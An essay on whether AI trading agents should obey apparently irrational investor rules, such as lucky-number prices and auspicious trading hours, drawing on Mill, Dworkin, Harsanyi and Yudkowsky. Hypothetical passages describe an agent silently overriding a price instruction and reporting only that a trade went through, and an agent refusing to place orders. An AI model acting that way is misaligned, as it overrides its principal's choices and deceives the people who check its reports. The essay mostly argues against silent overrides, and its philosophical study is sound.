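# Should AI agents follow preferences that look irrational, such as lucky numbers and auspicious times?

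## What the question is

An AI agent is an AI system that can act for someone, for example by placing orders, as well as give answers. During 2026 several brokers opened their customers' accounts to such agents, so a person can now tell an agent in ordinary words how to invest their money. Most instructions have an obvious purpose, but when one seems to serve no purpose the person has, it is unclear whether the agent should carry it out, correct it, or warn the person first.

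Suppose an investor gives an AI agent an account with $10,000 to build up a share portfolio over the coming year, and sets three rules. Order prices should end in 8 and never in 4 (the price rule). The agent must never buy a stock whose listing code contains a 4 (the code rule). It may trade only at times that a religious or traditional calendar marks as auspicious (the hour rule).

### The three rules

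The price rule comes from the sound of Chinese words. "Eight" sounds like "to prosper" in both Mandarin (*bā* and *fā*) and Cantonese (*baat* and *faat*). In Mandarin, "four" (*sì*) differs from "death" (*sǐ*) only in tone. In 2003 Sichuan Airlines paid 2.33 million yuan, about $280,000, for a telephone number that ended in eight eights. The developers of 39 Conduit Road, an apartment tower in Hong Kong, left out every floor number with a 4 in it and numbered the floor above the 68th as the 88th. These associations vary among Chinese people. Among the Teochew, a Chinese dialect group, 4 is lucky, and people give New Year money in sums such as $4 or $44. Heng Pang Kiat, a Teochew businessman in Singapore, picked number 44 for his house when he could have had anything from 38 to 52. An agent that guessed at such a rule from a customer's surname would sometimes avoid the numbers the customer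 prefers.

In practice the price rule applies to limit orders, which are orders to buy or sell only at a stated price or better. Suppose a share is offered at $20.41. The nearest order prices ending in 8 are $20.38 and $20.48. An order to buy at $20.38 waits, and if the price never drops that far, the investor never gets the share. An order to buy at $20.48 normally fills at once at $20.41, because a limit order fills at the best price available. The investor's statement then shows a price ending in 1. This may not be acceptable to the investor, because the instruction doesn't specify whether the 8 should be on the order or on the statement.

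A listing code is the short label under which an exchange lists a share. American exchanges use letters (Ford is F), so the code rule has no effect there. Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen use digits. Alibaba's Hong Kong code is 9988, and the Hong Kong company Wharf has long traded as 0004. Codes in Shanghai and Shenzhen have six digits, and the first three mostly indicate the exchange and the type of listing. If the last three digits were evenly distributed, about 27 percent of companies would have a 4 among them (1 − 0.9³). So the code rule can prevent the investor from buying many of the companies in a market, while the price rule only shifts an order by a few cents.

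The investor might use either of two calendars for the hour rule. The Chinese almanac, *tung shing* in Cantonese, lists suitable and unsuitable activities for each day and sorts the day's twelve two-hour periods into good and bad. The Hindu almanac, the *panchang*, is based on the positions of the sun and moon. Astrologers use it to choose a *muhurta*, a favourable time to begin something. Many people also avoid *Rahu Kaal*, a period lasting one eighth of the daylight, which falls at a different time each weekday. On a Friday when the sun rises and sets at six, it runs from 10:30 to noon. Because Rahu Kaal moves with local sunrise, an agent needs to know which city's times to use as well as which calendar the investor follows.

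Each of these rules restricts what the agent may do, and none has an obvious connection with a company's prospects. Economists have measured what habits like these cost the people who keep them.

### Trading agents in 2026

On 27 May the US brokerage app Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account, where the agent could use only the money the customer had put in. Connecting an agent took some technical skill. Four months later the company put agents inside the app itself, and Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. A customer picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model, names the agent and types requests in plain English, from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to whole strategies. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time.

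Robinhood's own announcement (Robinhood, 2026) was less definite about timing ("coming soon to eligible U.S. customers"). It adds that customers approve each trade by hand unless they switch that setting off. A planned feature called Loops would turn a strategy into a standing instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. The hour rule is such a condition. Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of US stocks and funds around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening, so a customer whose auspicious period falls at two in the morning could still trade then.

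Most people who can use these agents don't. By late September a little over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, about half a percent of all customers. On 27 October Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, told investors that those accounts held more than $250 million and that use was accelerating, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Customers had close to $400 billion on the platform, so agents managed roughly one dollar in 1,600. Agents use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but the tools listed on Robinhood's support page *Trading with your agent* include looking up a quote and checking a balance, so the number of actual trades is surely much smaller.

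Other firms gave AI assistants access to their services in the same months. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a tool on 11 June that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and make payments from a customer's account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to AI assistants, The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reported.

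The code rule would matter most at Interactive Brokers, because the more than 170 markets its clients can trade in include Hong Kong. The firm also loosened its requirement for human approval within months. When Interactive Brokers (2026) connected its accounts to Claude on 1 June, the subtitle of the press release was "The Client Approves Every Trade." In October Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorize an AI system to watch more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and to submit trades on criteria the client defines. Bulusu (2026) noted in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that clients give those criteria in natural language and do not have to approve each order. An investor who uses this service with the three rules may not learn how the agent handled them until the shares are in the account.

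These firms count accounts and dollars, so their figures do not show how many customers give instructions like the investor's. Still, a system that accepts any criteria a client can put into words will accept the investor's.

### When a preference is irrational, and when it only looks it

The principal is the person the agent acts for and takes instructions from, in this case the investor. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's own ends, given one's evidence. It does not determine which ends one should have.

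By that definition, the price rule is irrational only if the investor wants nothing from the account except money, has good evidence that the rule loses money, and keeps to it anyway. The agent receives the same instruction whether or not these conditions hold, so it can't tell from the instruction alone. The account may be a gift for a grandmother who will read every statement and would hate to find a 4 in it. Or the investor may believe that other buyers avoid codes with a 4, which would make those shares hard to sell later. That belief could be true or false, and checking it takes market data rather than a view about superstition. Circumstances matter too. Someone who trades too much might adopt the hour rule because it shuts the account for most of the day, and someone else might keep it because a business partner insists.

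People can also make the opposite mistake and trust an instruction that looks sensible but has little evidence behind it. In its launch post, Coinbase suggests asking an agent to find the best time of day to buy ether, a cryptocurrency. The agent pulls 30 days of hourly prices, finds the hour at which ether has traded lowest, and sets up a $20 purchase at that hour every day for two weeks. With 24 hours to compare and only 30 days of prices for each, some hour will come out lowest even if the time of day makes no difference, and the agent never checks whether the pattern will last. An investor who picked an auspicious hour from an almanac could place the same $20 order at the same minute each day, and it is not obvious that the price chart is a better guide than the almanac to tomorrow's price.

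An agent might aim to satisfy the principal's actual preference or their idealized preference. The actual preference is what they now want or have asked for, mistakes included. The idealized preference is what they would want after correcting false beliefs and errors of reasoning. If the investor keeps the hour rule only because they falsely believe that auspicious trades earn more, their actual preference is to wait for the hour, and their idealized preference is to trade whenever the price is right. If they would keep the rule even after learning that it earns nothing, the two preferences agree.

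An investor who would want something else if they knew more is not necessarily irrational, because instrumental rationality depends on the evidence a person has. An investor who grew up among people who credited their success to the almanac, and who never met a reason to doubt them, may be choosing sensibly on bad information. An agent deciding what to do usually needs to know what the person would want if they knew more, rather than whether they are irrational.

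### What the agent can do

In the earlier example, a share is on offer at $20.41. If the investor has made clear that the price they pay must itself end in 8, the agent has six options.

- It can obey: place the order at $20.38 and wait.
- It can obey after a warning, telling the investor that the order may never go through and then placing it at $20.38.
- It can ask what the rule is for, or whether the investor would accept an exception.
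- It can refuse to place an order under the rule, and leave the investor to place it by hand.
- It can override the instruction openly, which means buying at $20.41 and saying so.
- It can override silently, buying at $20.41 and reporting only that the purchase went through.

Warning is easy to confuse with asking, and refusing with overriding. A warning gives the investor information, while a question gets information from them, so an agent that does not know why the rule exists may have more need to ask. If the agent refuses, the investor has no shares and can go elsewhere, but if it overrides the rule, they own shares on terms they had ruled out.

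The effect of each option depends on the account's settings. If the investor must approve each trade, an open override is only a suggestion, because the investor sees the $20.41 price and can say no. If approval is off, the agent buys before the investor can object. One of Robinhood's tools already lets an agent simulate an order and receive warnings before placing the real one. A silent override would also leave traces. In May, Robinhood said that its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. But somebody must first notice that a trade looks wrong, and an investor who sees a good price may never check.

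FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what their users intended, according to The News International. The usual concern is a vague instruction that the agent has to interpret, such as cutting exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The investor's rules are a cleaner test because they leave little to interpret once the calendar and the city are settled, so an agent that buys at $20.41 has understood the rule but not followed it.

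Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" and that they assume all risk for the trades an agent places. Under those terms, the investor bears the loss whether following the rule turns out to be expensive or the agent drops the rule and the trade goes badly.

### Four positions

There are four main answers to what the agent should do:

1. The agent should carry out the instruction as the principal gave it, whatever the reason behind it.
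2. The agent should follow the principal's idealized preference, even where that means departing from the instruction.
3. The agent should warn the principal of what the instruction is likely to cost, and then obey if the principal still wants it.
4. The answer depends on the agent's role, so that an agent which only executes orders owes the principal something different from one which gives advice, much as the law treats brokers and advisers differently.

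## The case for carrying out the instruction as given

An agent that follows actual preferences would place the order at $20.38 and wait, whatever the investor's reason for wanting the 8. Philosophers and economists have defended people's freedom to make such choices, mostly against governments and public opinion. Their arguments only partly apply to an AI agent, because an agent can disregard an instruction without stopping the investor from doing anything.

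### Mill on foolish choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to stop them from harming other people. Their own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant." This harm principle protects conduct that other people think "foolish, perverse, or wrong", as long as the person bears the consequences. On this view, the investor may run a $10,000 account by the almanac, and a government that banned the hour rule to protect investors from themselves would wrong them.

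The money does have to be the investor's own to lose. Mill argued that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his family deserves blame, and perhaps punishment, for failing his creditors and family. Mill thought he would deserve just as much if he had put their money into "the most prudent investment". So if the $10,000 is a child's school fees, the objection is to putting it in shares at all, with or without the price rule.

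Mill thought adults should be left to make their own choices partly because even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders who overrule a private choice have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply even when true. An agent that ignores an investor's rule about having an 8 in the price relies on the same kind of presumption. Perhaps most people who insist on an 8 lose a little money by it, but the agent doesn't know that this investor's grandmother will read the statement. Mill's argument doesn't extend to share prices, however. If the investor trades only at auspicious hours because they think those trades earn more, an agent with decades of market data may know better than they do whether that is true. The argument from knowledge is therefore strong when the investor simply wants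 the rule followed, but fairly weak when they follow it because they expect it to make money.

Mill also valued choosing for its own sake. He thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even when another way would be better in itself. People develop judgement, foresight and self-control only by using them, and they use them more when they decide more for themselves. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace men and women with automatons, even ones that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and say prayers. An investor who hands a portfolio to an AI agent has already given up most of the decisions, since the agent may choose the companies and the amounts. The three rules may be the only part of the plan that came from the investor, and if the agent drops them, almost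 nothing in the account reflects the investor's own choices.

It is fair to object that the investor may not have chosen the rules either. "He who does anything because it is the custom makes no choice," Mill wrote, and avoiding 4 is a custom. He used China as a warning, claiming that it had stood still for thousands of years because everyone there lived by the same maxims. He also excluded "backward states of society" from the harm principle and accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. Someone defending the almanac can't accept all of this, but can still rely on the harm principle, which applies to copied choices as well as original ones. Mill also treated customs as evidence of what other people have learned, which each adult may weigh for their own case. And an investor in Ohio who consults a *panchang* when nobody else they know has heard of one looks more like the eccentrics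 Mill admired than the conformists he criticized.

Mill held that the errors people make against advice are "far outweighed" by the evil of letting others constrain them for their own good, but he did not measure either. In his 1972 paper *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin found two kinds of argument in Mill's essay, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from utility supports only a presumption against interfering, because a particular interference might do more good than harm. Dworkin thought that even the argument from free choice leaves room for some paternalism. The presumption is hard to overcome for the price rule, since there is usually so little to gain by interfering. The case for interfering with the code rule is stronger, because that rule could exclude about a quarter of the companies in a market.

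### Changing an 8 to a 7

Mill was mainly worried about laws and public opinion, and an agent that alters an order is neither. Paternalism is a wider idea, since one individual can treat another paternalistically. Dworkin returned to it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), where he proposed three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

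1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Suppose an investor tells an agent to sell 100 shares at $20.48. Other sellers are waiting at that price, so the agent enters $20.47 instead, which puts the investor's shares ahead of theirs in the queue. It reports only that the sale went through. The shares probably sell sooner, but the investor gets a dollar less than they asked for.

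Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define, but he counts lying as a clear case, along with withholding information that a person has a right to have. The investor has a right to know the price of their own order, so a report that leaves it out is enough to count as interference. If the agent adds that it followed the instructions, it also lies. Dworkin sees no interference when a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, whereas the investor already owns the shares.

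The investor did not consent to the 7, or refuse it, because they never heard of it. Dworkin points out that acting without someone's consent includes cases where they are unaware of what is happening. If the investor had earlier switched on a setting that let the agent move a price by one cent to get a sale, they would have consented in advance, and the change would not be paternalistic.

Whether the third condition holds depends on why the agent changed the price. If the exchange accepts prices only in steps of five cents, no order can end in 8, and the change has nothing to do with the investor's welfare. If a broker built the agent to close sales quickly because the broker earns more that way, the change is self-serving, which is hardly better than paternalism. The change is paternalistic if the agent makes it because it believes a quicker sale is better for the investor. Readers who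 doubt that software has beliefs can ask instead why the developers designed it to behave this way.

So a silent change made for the investor's benefit meets all three conditions. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that the change fits even more easily, because it includes interfering with someone's decision-making as well as limiting their liberty. An investor who thinks the shares sold at $20.48 will plan the next order based on a false record. Telling the investor about the change avoids the deception, but if the trade has already gone through, the agent has still interfered.

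Calling an act paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong, and Dworkin prefers a definition that leaves the question open. Followers of Kant often reject paternalism absolutely, because they think that taking a decision away from an adult, however mistaken the adult is, treats that person as a means to their own good. They would object to the silent 7 even if it weren't paternalistic, because they object to lying.

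People who judge by consequences have less reason to rule out interference entirely, but Dworkin describes an argument that could lead them to a similar rule. Suppose that interference helps in a few cases and does harm in most, and that nobody can tell in advance which cases are which. Then a general policy of not interfering does better than deciding case by case. For an AI agent, this argument seems to merit more weight than the dignity of choosing, because it applies even if the investor's rule is unwise or harmful, as long as the agent is bad at picking out the rules that need correcting. The argument would weaken if agents became good at this, or if they could find out by asking. Mill would let a bystander seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, but an agent placing an order usually has time to warn the investor.

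### People without consistent preferences

A person's preferences are harder to follow if they aren't settled. The investor might insist on the hour rule in January and resent it in March, when a share they wanted rises 10 percent before the hour arrives. Conventional economics assumes that people have coherent preferences, meaning a stable and consistent ranking of their options, and counts them as better off when they get something they rank higher. Behavioural economists have found many choices that fit no such ranking. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the economist Robert Sugden regards these failures as systemic rather than as isolated mistakes. He thinks the best explanations of how people decide may not involve coherent preferences at all.

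Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, wanted to keep consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should decide what an economy provides, even if those choices are inconsistent. His criterion assesses an economy by the opportunities it gives people rather than by how well it satisfies their preferences. Richard Godden's review of Sugden's 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, quotes the underlying premise that each person, looking at their own case, is better off with more opportunity than with less. An option can be worth having even if the person would choose differently next week. Sugden also treats people as responsible agents, so the investor who is free to set the hour rule is also responsible for what it costs.

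The 2004 paper supports this with a model of a market in which rational arbitrageurs, traders who seek to profit from price differences, compete to trade with consumers who are not rational. Sugden showed that when competition reaches equilibrium, this economy satisfies the opportunity criterion. Roughly, a trader who notices a deal that some consumer would accept can make money by offering it, and rivals who notice it too have to offer better terms, so nobody has to judge whether the consumer is being sensible. In *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016), Sugden worked out a stronger version of the criterion for markets in which everyone faces the same prices, again without assuming coherent preferences.

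In the investor's case, the criterion favours an agent that will accept the hour rule over one that won't, because the investor can then trade with or without the rule. It also makes the complaint in March simple to handle, because the agent keeps to the rule until the investor changes it and doesn't have to work out whether the January or the March investor is the real one.

This simplicity has drawbacks. In the model, traders look for profit in other people's inconsistency, and other traders can easily anticipate an investor whose orders always end in 8. *Taking psychology seriously*, a paper in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, calls the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it takes too little account of psychology. For example, someone who keeps the hour rule out of dread may feel less free with the rule than without it, and counting their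 options would miss that. Still, an agent that trades at the forbidden hour anyway may not help, since it might only give the investor something else to dread.

### One model for millions of people

Mill said his strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public usually interferes "wrongly, and in the wrong place", because majorities judge by little except their own tastes. He thought people's lives need to differ because people do. Boots fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he thought lives were harder to fit than boots. He also worried that the people of his day increasingly read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes.

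Widely used AI agents would give this worry a new form. Human brokers disagree about what is silly, so a customer whose broker laughs at the hour rule can switch to one who consults an almanac. Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers, by contrast, choose among models from two companies. If both companies trained their models to ignore calendars, the hour rule would disappear from every account those models run, even though no customer or legislature had decided that it should.

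Agents would also correct customers inconsistently. A model might accept Coinbase's plan for buying ether at the cheapest hour, because it looks like analysis, but correct a customer who chooses the hour from an almanac, although the evidence for both is weak. Mill thought that people discover the worth of different ways of living by trying them. If agents always overrode the almanac's hours, nobody would find out whether following them had kept some people from trading too much.

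Obedience is also a single policy applied to everyone, but its results vary as much as the customers' instructions do. A stronger objection is that a developer could train an agent to correct each customer by that customer's own values instead of a common standard. If that worked, the agents would not make people more alike. If it worked badly, an agent would probably apply the developer's idea of good sense wherever it knew little about the customer, as it often would with someone who has typed only three rules.

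Obedience also makes an agent easier to check. Suppose the agent places 200 orders in a year, and six have prices that do not end in 8. If its job is to follow the price rule, those six are errors, and the investor can find them by sorting a spreadsheet. If it may override wishes it considers pointless, each could be a deliberate improvement, a misreading, a software fault or the result of an outsider tampering with its instructions. The investor, or support staff comparing the customer's request with the trades, would have to ask for the reasons and decide whether to believe them. An agent that makes exceptions to harmless rules also gives the investor less reason to trust it with important ones, such as a spending limit.

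Mill argued that people should mostly observe general rules in their dealings with one another, so that everyone knows what to expect, but should be free in their own concerns. That distinction fits this case fairly well, since the 8 is the investor's own concern and placing the order is part of the agent's dealings with the investor. The need for predictability counts heavily against silent or open-ended overrides, but much less against narrow exceptions that the investor knows about. An agent allowed to move any price by one cent, and required to record each change, would be almost as easy to check as one that never moves a price.

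### From a right to be left alone to a right to be helped

Most of these arguments explain why nobody should stop the investor from keeping the three rules, but the investor also wants an agent to carry them out. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gave a reason to think that this needs a separate argument. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Scanlon allowed that the man may have some claim on other people for help with the monument. But even though the man cares more about the monument than about eating properly, it does not follow that this claim is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both kinds of help would be equally burdensome to give.

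Scanlon argued that when people compare claims in this way, they seem to use an objective standard, one that does not rest solely on the preferences of those affected. By such a standard, having enough food is more urgent than building a monument. He admitted that the reasons for using one seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. He also noticed that people consider it especially urgent that others not interfere with their religion. So someone could consistently hold that the hour rule, if it is religious, deserves strong protection against a ban, but that nobody has much duty to stay up until two in the morning to help the investor keep it.

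Mill also allowed for refusing to help. He thought people may withhold "optional good offices" from someone whose folly puts them off, and that the worst they may do is leave him to himself. An agent that refuses to place orders under the price rule does roughly this, since the investor can still place them by hand. But neither philosopher's point justifies overriding the rule, which goes beyond withholding help. An agent that buys at $20.41 with the investor's money is much more like someone who takes the man's money and builds a granary with it than someone who declines to work on the monument.

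Supporters of obedience can also reply that an agent engaged to act for someone has already agreed to help. A mason who has accepted the monument builder's commission owes him a monument, even if the mason doesn't share his faith, while a passer-by owes him very little. The law holds human agents to a duty of this kind. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gives the reply some support by analogy. He described a person who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organizer, although the career will leave them worse off overall, and who can't manage it without help from friends or family. He thought that friends or family may have reason to help, depending on their relation to the person, whereas the concern people owe to others in general is more limited. He was writing about close relationships, and a brokerage agent doesn't have one with its client. But if a relationship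 can give someone reason to help with an aim that won't make the other person better off, an agreement to carry out instructions might plausibly do so too.

The monument case also differs from the investor's because it involves the competing claims of different people. Scanlon was looking for a standard to weigh such claims, which anyone with a limited amount of help to give needs. The investor's agent acts for one person, and typing an 8 takes nothing away from anyone who is hungry.

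The strength of the reply depends on what the agent agreed to do. A mason can turn down a commission, and a broker could announce that its agents will not follow calendar rules, so that customers who want those rules followed can look elsewhere. That is a fair way to refuse if those customers have an alternative, but they may not, again because there are only a few models to choose from. Refusing halfway through is worse, because by then the investor has handed over the money and made plans that depend on the rules.

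Whether the agent should follow the instruction also depends on whose point of view it should take. Scanlon observed that people making their own decisions mostly think about their particular aims and seldom about their overall well-being, while a benefactor has reason to ask what would actually benefit the person. An agent acting in the investor's place should therefore treat the 8 as something the investor wants, though a benefactor could reasonably ask whether it does them any good. Agreeing to take instructions looks more like acting in someone's place. But the investor gave the agent a goal as well as three rules. If the share never falls to $20.38, the agent can follow the price rule all year and buy nothing, and the instruction leaves unclear whether the investor would rather have the 8 or the share.

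## The case for following what the principal would want if fully informed

One way to settle whether the investor would rather have the lucky 8 or the share is to consider their idealized preference, meaning what they would want if they knew the facts. Several economists and philosophers have argued that a person's good depends on this preference, and that people can be mistaken in what they actually want.

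### The patient who asks for the wrong medicine

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi described a patient called Ron who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron thinks B is, and B would do almost nothing against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi defined an informed preference as what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it, so Ron's actual preference is for B but his informed preference is for A. An actual preference that differs from the informed one is mistaken. In a 1970s essay, Harsanyi had called much the same idea "true preferences", and had also required that the person reason with great care, in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

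This keeps Ron's own wants as the standard. He wants to recover and A will cure him, so A is better for him without anyone else having to judge that health is better than sickness. Informed preferences also don't have to look sensible to other people. Harsanyi thought only a drug user's own considered judgement could settle whether they would be better off without the drug. He also mentioned that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather be in pain and think clearly. By the same reasoning, an investor who knows exactly what an 8 costs and still wants it has an informed preference for the 8.

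Harsanyi excluded some wants altogether. He did not count compulsive hand-washing as a real preference if the person would love to be rid of the compulsion. The same may apply to an investor who checks every price for a 4 and hates doing it. He also excluded tastes that people talk themselves into to be fashionable.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and Brandt counts the desire as irrational if it fades. Suppose an investor learned as a child to dread the number 4. Hearing once that the dread has no basis may not change anything, so the investor would have to recall the facts each time a 4 comes up. If the dread still remained, Brandt would call the wish to avoid 4 rational, however odd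 its origin.

Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), changed the question to what your informed self would want your actual self to want. This matters because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed investor has no use for a beginner's guide to shares, but would want the actual investor to read one. The informed investor may not care about 8s either. But if the actual investor would lie awake over a 4 on the statement, however often someone explained that it was harmless, the informed one might want them to have their 8s at a cost of three cents a share.

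These theories are mainly about what is good for a person, and it takes a further argument to show what anyone may do about it. Ron's doctor can be certain that A is the better medicine and still have no right to secretly add it to his drip.

### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) adapted the idea for AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, which is what he would want if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky thought that handing over box A would not really help Fred.

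Yudkowsky lists many ways to respond, including advising Fred to change his mind, opening both boxes so that he can look, giving him box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Opening the boxes gets Fred his diamond and leaves the choice to him. Moving the diamond also gets it to him, but he leaves thinking he guessed right. An agent can therefore serve the investor's volition without overriding anything, so "follow the idealized preference" does not by itself require buying at $20.41.

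Yudkowsky's full proposal was for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. It would be guided by what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, wherever those wishes agreed. Managing one person's brokerage account is a much smaller task, and the proposal doesn't address what to do for someone whose wishes differ from everyone else's. But some of the tools he devised also work for one person.

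Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree. At medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at long distance they could not understand it at all. For an investor who wants profit, the fact that a lucky 8 in the price earns nothing is at short distance. He uses "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes. An investor is muddled if they would complain about a price without an 8 and also complain about failing to get the share. When a person's wishes are too muddled, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer rather than guess.

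He also thought that advice to do something should lose weight with distance much faster than advice to avoid something. A wiser self's warning that "you will regret this" deserves attention even when its reasons are hard to follow, but its recommendation of a particular course for incomprehensible reasons deserves much less. An agent could therefore hold back a ruinous order with less confidence about the investor's volition than it would need to place an order the investor never asked for.

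Yudkowsky thought people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what the friends say they want. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. He did not extend this limit to genies, and considered a genie that explains why a wish is deadly and then grants it anyway hardly better than a murderer. A trading agent has more data than a friend does, but it may know very little about the investor beyond three rules and a balance, and losing three cents a share is a small harm. The limit for human helpers therefore seems to suit the agent better, at least until an instruction threatens most of the account.

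Yudkowsky also said that a volition should be extrapolated in the way the person would wish. A fully informed investor would have views about how the agent should behave as well as about shares. The investor would know that agents sometimes misjudge people, that silent changes spoil the records, and that unrequested corrections are annoying. Such an investor might well want the agent to follow instructions and speak up when something looks wrong. If so, an agent that overrides the price rule to satisfy the investor's idealized preference gets that preference wrong.

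### Six things an agent could aim for

The informed preference is only one target among several. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six, mostly with one person and one agent in mind. For the share on offer at $20.41, they could lead an agent to do quite different things:

| Target | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Places the order at $20.38 and waits |
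| Expressed intentions | Works out whether the investor meant the 8 to appear on the order or on the statement, and acts on that |
| Revealed preferences | Looks at past trades, and buys at $20.41 if the investor has often dropped the 8 to get a share |
| Informed preferences | Buys at $20.41 if the investor would do so without false beliefs about the 8 |
| Interests or well-being | Does what is objectively best for the investor, which might mean paying off a credit card before buying any shares |
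| Values | Does what it morally ought to do by the investor's or society's standards, which might rule out the company altogether |

Gabriel thought that informed preferences would avoid many errors caused by ignorance and poor reasoning, but he had two reservations. The agent would have to correct the wants it observes, so it could no longer claim to rely on observation alone. The correction would also leave harmful wants in place because, as Hume argued, a person can have full information, reason perfectly about means, and still want anything at all.

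Some philosophers would go further and say that ends themselves can be irrational. They would call someone irrational for giving up friends and health to count the blades of grass in a field, even if that person knew every relevant fact. An agent that adopted this view could dismiss the 8 even when the investor wants it for its own sake. Gabriel thought this stronger idea of rationality too disputed to build on, and he favoured principles that combine some direction from the user with limits set by interests and rights. An agent that followed the theories of Harsanyi, Brandt or Railton would not need the stronger idea. It would correct for the investor's errors of fact and reasoning and then accept whatever the investor would still want.

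*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because people's preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by having learned to expect little). The price rule is underspecified, since the investor has not said where the 8 should appear, and it may also be misinformed. An agent can resolve the underspecification by asking what the investor meant. It needs to consider what a better-informed investor would want only if the rule is misinformed.

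### The price rule, step by step

Harsanyi described a reasoned preference as one based on factual assumptions about what each option offers, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The preference is informed only if those assumptions are true and cover the important facts. This suggests a procedure. Suppose the investor says the account exists only to make money.

1. State the end, which is profit.
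2. State the belief that connects the rule to the end. Here it is that shares bought at a price ending in 8 go on to earn more.
3. Remove the belief and put the truth in its place. The company's fortunes do not depend on the last digit of anyone's order.
4. See what remains of the preference. The investor no longer has a reason to want an 8, and has to choose between buying now at $20.41 and waiting for $20.38.

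The informed investor might still wait for $20.38, since it is three cents cheaper than $20.41. Suppose the investor ends up paying 20 cents more than today's price if the order at $20.38 never fills. If *p* is the chance that it fills, waiting saves money on average only when 3*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above about 87 percent. On a day when the price keeps moving up and down by a few cents, an investor with no interest in lucky numbers might place the same order. Correcting the belief changes the reason for the order but may leave the order itself unchanged, so an agent would be wrong to buy at $20.41 just because it had identified a superstition.

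The fourth step can also leave more of the preference in place than the investor expects. Harsanyi noticed that people often come to enjoy for its own sake something they took up as a means, and he called this transmutation. His example is an engineering student who learns mathematics because it is useful and becomes fascinated by it. Similarly, an investor who adopted the price rule for profit ten years ago may have grown fond of it. They would then still be fond of the rule without the belief, perhaps because of what an 8 means to them or their family.

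Transmutation also makes the first step less secure. Harsanyi warned that it can turn making money into the central activity of someone's life, at the expense of things they would value more if they thought about it. The procedure takes the investor's desire for profit as given and examines their preference for the number 8. But if the investor first wanted money to look after their family, and now follows the markets during family dinners, the desire for profit may most need examining.

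### A devout investor's hour rule

Suppose instead that an investor avoids trading during Rahu Kaal out of religious devotion. It is 10:45 on a Friday morning, Rahu Kaal lasts until noon, and the price of a share they want is rising. The agent asks what the investor is trying to achieve. The investor wants to prosper and to begin things at a proper time, and follows the rule because they believe the hour matters.

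If the agent treats this belief as an error and removes it, the investor has no reason to wait, so the agent buys at 10:45. If it leaves religious beliefs alone, it waits until noon. The investor and the procedure are the same in both cases, so the result depends on what the developer decided about religion. Full information would settle the matter in principle, because a fully informed person would know whether the hour matters, but nobody can give an agent that information.

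*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint more generally. It argues that economists and philosophers who try to clean up preferences have to bring in outside judgements, such as what counts as "full information", that the preferences themselves don't settle. The choice of judgements hardly matters for the price rule, since people who disagree about almost everything can agree that a digit doesn't affect a company's profits, but it determines the answer for the hour rule.

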